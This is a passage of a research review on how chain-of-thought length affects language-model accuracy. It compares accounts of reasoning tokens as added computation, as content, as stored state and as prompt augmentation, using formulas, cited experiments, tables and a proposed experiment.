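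The link to attention is also uncertain. The researchers suggest that attention spreads more thinly as the text grows, so each step retrieves the state less reliably. Total capacity is clearly not the limit, because a list of 16 items has only about $2^{44}$ possible orderings, and they estimate that a single attention layer in a model of GPT-3's size could distinguish about $2^{18{,}425}$ states. In five open-weight models, attention did spread out with each step, and accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out (correlations of −0.68 to −0.74). But both change as puzzles get longer, so they would be correlated in any case. By the paper's calculation, the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors that the formula requires. The rest would have to come from weaker attention to the tokens that hold the state, which the researchers did not measure.

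This explanation requires the tokens to record the exact state of the puzzle so that later passes can read it. That again fits the state account, because the record could be in any code. If extra text draws attention away from the state, irrelevant text should do so too, so the damage would not depend on what the text means.

### Fewer choices at each step

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats answering a question as choosing one of $K$ possible answers. With more possible answers, each has fewer training examples and lies closer to its neighbours in the space of inputs, so the answers are harder for a model to tell apart. In the paper's derivation, the error of a single choice grows in proportion to $K^{2/q}$, where $q$ is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary.

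A chain of thought replaces one large choice with several small ones. If $N$ equal steps together pick out one of $K$ answers, each step chooses between $K^{1/N}$ options. Adding up the errors gives

$$\text{total error} \propto N K^{2/(qN)}$$

which is smallest at

$$N^* = \frac{2}{q}\ln K$$

Suppose there are 64 possible answers and $q$ is 2. The error of a choice is then proportional to the number of options, and the formula gives a best length of 4.2 steps.

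| Steps | Options per step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 17 |
| 24 | 1.2 | 28.5 |

A value of 1.4 options per step describes a trace with redundant choices. When several routes lead to the same answer, choosing between them does little to narrow down the answer, but the model can still go wrong at each choice.

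The best number of options per step is $e^{q/2}$, or about 2.7 in this example. Nadgir and colleagues therefore predict that further reasoning raises the error if a task's steps already offer fewer options than this, and lowers it, up to a point, if they offer more. They tested this by training small transformers on artificial logic problems, in which a chain of true-or-false values branches like a tree. As predicted, lengthening the chains with redundant steps lowered accuracy when each step had few branches and raised it when each had many.

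The formula also treats difficulty differently from Wu and colleagues' model. Their best length depends on how many operations a problem needs, while Nadgir and colleagues' depends on how many answers are possible. Under Nadgir and colleagues' formula, a hard problem with only two possible answers would need very little reasoning. That seems wrong for a problem such as following a long list of instructions for rearranging cups and then answering a yes-or-no question. The formula accounts for errors that come from limited training data, but not for the limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass.

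Both formulas predict that more capable models do best with shorter reasoning. Nadgir and colleagues explain that a better model captures more of the directions that matter, which raises the effective $q$ and lowers $N^*$.

They also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and MATH500, and DeepSeek-V3 on AIME problems. Five prompts asked for increasingly detailed work, from showing only the important steps to explaining each one and checking it twice. Error was usually lowest at an intermediate length. However, the prompts changed what the models wrote as well as how much, and the researchers chose the grouping of AIME problems that gave the clearest pattern. Even then, the hardest group had no clear best length. They acknowledge that these experiments don't prove a best length exists.

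In this explanation, the tokens must carry information because each useful token narrows down the answer and later steps build on that choice. The tokens don't have to be readable to a person. Once the remaining choices are redundant, extra tokens lower accuracy if they carry any risk of error.

The formula is hard to apply to a real test because its result depends so much on $q$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so $K$ is 1,000. The best length is about seven steps if $q$ is 2, but less than one step if $q$ is 15, which would mean models should answer AIME problems without reasoning. Estimates of $q$ can easily differ by that much. For a set of images used to test their scaling law, the researchers obtained 6.45, while an earlier study had estimated 15 ± 5. Since long reasoning helps greatly on AIME, the formula is more useful for explaining why a best length might exist than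 for predicting it.

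## Does falling accuracy refute the pure added-computation account?

The pure added-computation account holds that reasoning tokens help only by giving the model more computation, and that what they say makes no difference. Falling accuracy seems to refute it in three lines:

1. If tokens help only by adding computation, then adding more of them never lowers accuracy.
2. Adding more of them sometimes does lower accuracy.
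3. So tokens do not help only by adding computation.

The logic is valid, and accuracy does sometimes fall. Hu and colleagues list several studies in which accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then declines. Some of those studies compared answers of different natural lengths, where an error may have caused the long trace. Gema and colleagues avoided this problem by raising Claude Opus 4's reasoning budget on counting questions, and accuracy still fell. Zhou, Rong and Lin also avoided it by continuing from correct answers, and they measured a small loss.

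The argument's opening line is its weak point, because the pure account doesn't imply that extra computation is harmless. To conclude that more tokens never hurt, we also have to assume that a model can ignore computation it doesn't need without losing accuracy.

### The no-cost premise

This assumption is easy to miss because it is true, near enough, of the best network that could exist. Let $A_w(n)$ be the accuracy of a network with weights $w$ after $n$ extra tokens, and let

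$$A_{\text{best}}(n) = \max_w A_w(n)$$

$A_{\text{best}}(n)$ does not fall as $n$ grows, because the best network can ignore unnecessary tokens. A trained model has fixed weights, so its accuracy $A_w(n)$ can fall while $A_{\text{best}}(n)$ stays level.

One thing a trained model can lose to surplus tokens is attention. Attention gives every earlier position a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share left for the evidence, meaning the text that contains the answer, as

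$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s$ is the score of the evidence and the $s_j$ are the scores of everything else. Suppose the evidence scores 8 and a neutral token scores 0. Then 1,000 neutral tokens leave the evidence a share of 75%, and 10,000 leave it 23%. Three rival statements that also score 8 would leave it 25% without any neutral tokens at all. So the same formula allows a cost from sheer length and a cost from content, and only measurement can show which matters more.

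In one small Qwen model, Liu found that the probability of the right answer barely fell until this share dropped to about 0.35, and then fell substantially. That might explain why accuracy holds up with a lot of filler and then collapses, but Liu did not alter the attention to test whether it caused the drop.

Taking attention away from the question doesn't always lower accuracy, either. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that without filler, DeepSeek V3's answer position put as much as 15.8% of its attention on the question. With filler, it put 3% to 4% on the question at the same layer and 13% to 18% on the dots. Accuracy still rose, because the dot positions had already processed information from the question and the answer position could use the results.

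### Meaningless text can lower accuracy too

A fall in accuracy is not by itself a sign that the content of the extra tokens matters, because accuracy can fall even when they contain nothing misleading. GPT-4.1 did worse on arithmetic after a count to 1,000 than after no count, and thousands of blank spaces lowered some small models' accuracy to the level of guessing.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that length itself lowers accuracy. They put up to 30,000 spaces between each problem's facts and its question. With 30,000 spaces, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each lost at least 7 points on every task, and Llama lost 48 points on adding up three variables from a list of 50. In one example, a model had to find $x_3$ from $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$. After 25,000 spaces, it wrote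 that $x_2$ equals 100 and, three lines later, that it did not have the value of $x_2$.

They then moved all the spaces to the front, so that the facts and the question stood together at the end. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. A model can't work on a problem it hasn't reached yet, so the spaces can't have helped with the problem, and this version mostly measures the harm they do.

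Larger models performed better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on the variable task with any number of spaces, and Gemini's accuracy on GSM8K went up.

Du and colleagues also hid the extra tokens from attention, leaving only the gap in position numbers, and accuracy still fell. They conclude that length alone lowers accuracy. Liu objects that such gaps never occur in training, and shows that hiding neutral text can lower accuracy more than leaving it visible. The table gives one of Liu's comparisons, for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on MMLU questions padded to 4,096 tokens.

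| Padding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, hidden from attention | 53.9% |
| Spaces | 36.0% |

Padding with spaces lowered accuracy by 23 points and neutral text by less than two, although neither contains any information about the question. So even when meaningless padding lowers accuracy, the number of tokens may not be the cause. Spaces probably do more harm because long runs of them are very strange input.

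A fall in accuracy is therefore no proof that content matters, and the three-line argument fails.

### Computation with costs

A defender of the pure account can now offer a better version of it. Extra tokens add useful computation, but they also take up attention and move the model away from the kind of text it saw in training. Accuracy rises while the benefit grows faster than the cost, and falls afterwards. Adding a constant cost per token to the logarithmic pattern from o1 gives

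$$A(n) = a + b\log_2 n - cn$$

which peaks at

$$n^* = \frac{b}{c\ln 2}$$

Suppose each doubling of reasoning length adds 5 points of accuracy and each 1,000 tokens subtracts 1. Accuracy then peaks at about 7,200 tokens, 8 points above its level at 1,000. It is 3 points below the peak at 16,000 tokens and 14 below at 32,000. This looks a lot like the published curves, although the formula depends only on the number of tokens and not on their content.

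But the formula can fit almost any curve with a single peak if we choose $b$ and $c$ after seeing the results. Opus 4 lost accuracy on the counting questions when the distractors were mathematics or code, but models lost almost none when the distractors were about philosophy. The defender could give mathematical distractors a high $c$ and philosophical ones a low $c$, but $c$ would then only relabel the effect of content.

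An intermediate position is that tokens help only by adding computation but can harm through their content. This is consistent, but I see little reason to accept it. If a false statement in a model's own trace leads it to a wrong answer, the model must be using the trace's content, and it would be odd if a true statement could never help in the same way.

### Comparing the fall with filler of the same length

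Researchers can test whether added length itself lowers accuracy by using filler text to estimate the effect separately from the disputed curve. Suppose a model's accuracy falls when its trace grows from 2,000 tokens to 8,000. Researchers could keep the first 2,000 tokens, replace the other 6,000 with neutral text, and ask for the answer. If the number of tokens caused the fall, the neutral text should lower accuracy at least as much, because it takes up as much room but lacks the serial computation that generated tokens provide. A clearly smaller fall would count against the view that added tokens provide useful computation but also lower accuracy by taking up room. A larger fall would settle little, because the filler might be unfamiliar to the model, as the spaces were.

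Existing experiments only come close to this. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text around it, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was right at least 96% of the time. When the neutral text was replaced with sentences of the same form, some giving other codes for the river, the model was right 11% to 21% of the time. At 2,048 tokens, one other code for the river cut the probability of the right answer to roughly a quarter, and two cut it to about a tenth.

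This comparison holds length fixed, but it exaggerates the model's weakness. Nothing in the text marks one code for the river as the right one, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. A reasoning trace that gives two values for the same quantity poses a similar problem, except that the model can check them against the question. Liu also tested retrieval rather than reasoning, which leaves open whether length by itself harms reasoning.

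A comparison in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* points to the same conclusion. Judging by the sample problem, forty copies of an arithmetic question take up about as many tokens as a count to 1,000. Opus 4.5 scored 59.9% after forty copies, almost the same as after ten, but only 55.5% after the count to 1,000. The two tests used different numbers of problems, so a gap of about four points is only suggestive.

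### Falls and gains that depend on what the text says

Results that vary with the content of the text are harder to explain by added computation alone than any single falling accuracy curve. *Free Energy Heuristics* is a useful example because it includes control questions.

In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models answered two kinds of question under the same five instructions about length. Accuracy fell on the main questions as the reasoning got longer. On 14 control questions with well-defined answers, such as arithmetic, it stayed near 0.82, and the drop of 1.73 points from the shortest condition to the longest was indistinguishable from zero. If each added token lowered accuracy by a fixed amount, accuracy should have fallen on both kinds of question. However, 14 questions is a small set, and the same instruction may produce shorter reasoning on arithmetic than on the main questions.

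Misleading text in the prompt has a similar effect. Lee, Jo and colleagues found that longer answers did better on some benchmarks, but worse on all of them once the prompts contained such text. Because the answer lengths were not experimentally controlled, this is weak evidence that length caused the differences. But if extra tokens reduced accuracy by an amount that depended only on their number, there would be no reason to expect misleading text to reverse the relationship.

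The evidence about gains is stronger. Wang and Reid found that when two traces followed the same plan, the longer one tended to do better if its extra text contained checks, but not if it only repeated earlier material. They also had models' own 300-word solutions cut to about 27 words, keeping the steps, and found no detectable effect on accuracy over 300 problems. If the pure account were right, removing the other 270 words and the computation that came with them should have lowered accuracy. A drop of a point or two could have gone undetected in a sample of that size, but a loss of most of the benefit would have shown up.

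### The opposite inference

Some researchers have instead argued that the benefit of longer reasoning must come from computation alone, because it helps even when the added steps contain no new information. They usually cite Jin and colleagues' longer examples as evidence.

"No new information" is a slippery phrase here. The steps in a correct solution all follow from the question, and so does the answer. In the terms of information theory, any problem with a single definite answer has

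$$H(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = 0$$

which means that once we know the question, no uncertainty about the answer remains. By this standard even the answer itself adds no information. A written result, like the 3 in the apple problem, can still help a model that can't reach the answer within one forward pass.

Filler avoids this problem because it contains no steps, but a gain from filler shows only that computation is one source of the benefit. For Opus 4.5, that gain was small compared with the gain from written reasoning.

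Wang and Reid point out that different token sequences might help a model compute in different ways, which would make useful prose hard to distinguish from useful computation. The state account is one way to make that idea precise.

### Tokens as state

Levy and colleagues explain the state account with an analogy. You are in a room with a problem written on a whiteboard, and every ten seconds you lose all memory of what you have done. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You would probably write down intermediate results, but you might do several calculations in your head for each word and use abbreviations that nobody else could follow. Someone who read the board later could easily misunderstand how you solved the problem.

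Levy and colleagues use the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. A process that writes them one at a time needs the 14 to calculate 42, but the 14 isn't an explanation of how it did so. They warn that the written numbers are not a complete record of the work, because a process that calculated two numbers per pass could leave out every other one. They also warn that the numbers need not mean what they appear to mean, as when a process adds ten to every number it writes.

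Critics of the pure added-computation account accept that each token slightly increases what a forward pass can compute, by a fixed amount that doesn't depend on what the token is. Their view therefore allows filler tokens to improve accuracy. It also suggests how longer reasoning could lower accuracy, because a later token can overwrite a good result with a bad one.

Models may not actually use private codes. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on huge amounts of ordinary language may make a model more likely to store results in roughly the form a reader would expect.

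### Tokens as prompt augmentation

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop treating these tokens as thoughts. They claim only that the tokens need not make sense to a reader, and that any sense we find may be a by-product of training on human writing. They think readers should judge an answer by verifying it, not by how convincing the trace looks.

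Part of their evidence is the maze experiment with swapped search records. They add that accuracy dipped when the training data mixed correct and swapped records, and suggest that a model needs a consistent pattern more than a meaningful one. A simpler explanation could be that the model learned to rely on the records because they were sometimes right, which lowered its accuracy when they were wrong.

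In another experiment, ordinary language models fine-tuned on questions with correct final answers but incorrect reasoning did better than ones fine-tuned on correct reasoning.

They also reject trace length as a measure of effort. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long traces when given a grid with no walls, sometimes until it reached its length limit, although the search algorithm it had learned to imitate would have needed very few steps.

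As a possible direction for research, they propose thinking of the trace as an addition to the prompt, $PA$, that makes the model more likely to solve the task $T$:

$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + PA) > P(\text{solved} \mid T)$$

The model learns to add suitable text for each task, and this text needn't be readable. It has been compared to the meaningless-looking strings that can make a model ignore its safety training.

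Those strings work because of the exact tokens they contain, and a different string of the same length would usually do nothing. This is nearly the opposite of the pure added-computation account.

### Meaning and causal role

Two questions are easy to confuse: whether the tokens mean the same thing to a reader as to the model, and whether the answer depends on which tokens the model wrote. The table shows the four combinations.

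| | The answer depends on which tokens | The answer does not depend on which tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **The text means what it appears to mean** | Content account | A valid solution written after the model has settled on its answer |
| **The text need not mean what it appears to mean** | State account, prompt augmentation | Pure added-computation account |

In the left-hand column, what the written reasoning says affects the answer. If the content account is right, readers can also follow how it does so, and a mistake they find in the trace is a likely reason for a wrong answer. If the state account is right, changing a number in the trace still changes the answer, but perhaps not in the way a reader would expect. In the right-hand column, what the text says doesn't affect the answer. The text in the top right may be a good solution, but the model would have given the same answer without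 it. In the bottom right, any text of the same length would work as well.

A correct answer after invalid reasoning shows that the text does not mean what it appears to mean, or that the model did not need it, but not that any other text would have done as well. Testing that requires changing the tokens, as Wang and Reid did when they made a single step wrong. The fall in accuracy puts ordinary models in the left-hand column for those problems.

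The specific tokens a model reads can affect its accuracy even when they have no results to store. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that the kinds of filler that most reduced Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication without worked examples improved it most when the prompt included ten examples. Neither the content account nor the state account predicts this reversal.

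### The accounts against the findings

The next table compares the accounts with the main findings. "Expected" means that the finding follows from the account, "possible" that it is consistent with the account but doesn't follow from it, and "against" that it is hard to explain under the account.

| Finding | Computation, no cost | Computation with costs | Content account | State account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
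| Filler helps some recent models | Expected | Expected | Against | Possible |
| Written reasoning helps much more than filler | Against | Against | Expected | Expected |
| Very long filler lowers accuracy | Against | Expected | Possible | Possible |
| Distractors do more harm when they look like part of the calculation | Against | Against | Expected | Expected |
| Longer traces with the same plan are about as accurate | Against | Possible | Expected | Expected |
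| Extra text helps more when it contains checks | Against | Against | Expected | Possible |
| Swapped records work in mazes | Expected | Expected | Against | Possible |
| Swapped working does not help with long arithmetic | Against | Against | Expected | Expected |
| Shuffling invented tokens lowers accuracy | Against | Against | Possible | Expected |

Written reasoning adds serial computation that filler lacks, but only because its tokens depend on what the model has already worked out. Its advantage over filler therefore counts against both versions of the computation account.

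No evidence is listed against the state account, partly because it makes so few specific claims. It doesn't specify which results a model stores or in what form, so its supporters can explain a finding like the maze result by supposing that the model stores results in a code nobody has found. This is the same fault as choosing the drawbacks of longer reasoning after seeing the accuracy curve. The account would be more convincing if researchers could read the stored results out of a model and predict its answer from them.

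### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A better test would vary length, content and position independently. Researchers could take a model's own traces, cut each one at a point where the model answers correctly about half the time, and insert extra text before asking for the answer. They could vary three things:

- **Length:** 500, 2,000 or 8,000 tokens.
- **Content:** neutral prose, restatements of earlier steps, correct checks, or claims that give a wrong value for something in the trace.
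- **Position:** before the question, or after the cut.

With a baseline that has no extra text, this makes 25 conditions, all using the same problems.

Neutral prose before the question can't give the model extra computation on it, but it can still compete for attention when the model answers. The same prose after the cut can do both. Subtracting the first effect from the second estimates how much the added computation helps, provided that the distance between the question and the answer has little effect of its own. *Reading Between the Dots* found no gain from filler placed before the question, and Du and colleagues found a loss from spaces there, so the comparison seems workable.

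If tokens only add computation and have no harmful side effects, accuracy after the cut should rise with length, or at least never fall, whatever the text contains. If the added computation does have harmful side effects, accuracy can fall, but it should fall by the same amount for all four kinds of text. On the content account, neutral prose and restatements should have little effect at any length, checks should raise accuracy, and false values should lower it. The state account makes the same predictions for readable text. To distinguish it from the content account, the researchers would need to take a model with a private code, such as the one Ramji and colleagues trained, and insert correct and incorrect results written in that code.

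The main difficulty is that the model would not have written the inserted text, and unfamiliar text can lower accuracy regardless of its content. Researchers could reduce this problem by sampling many continuations from the model at each cut, sorting them by content, and inserting only these continuations.
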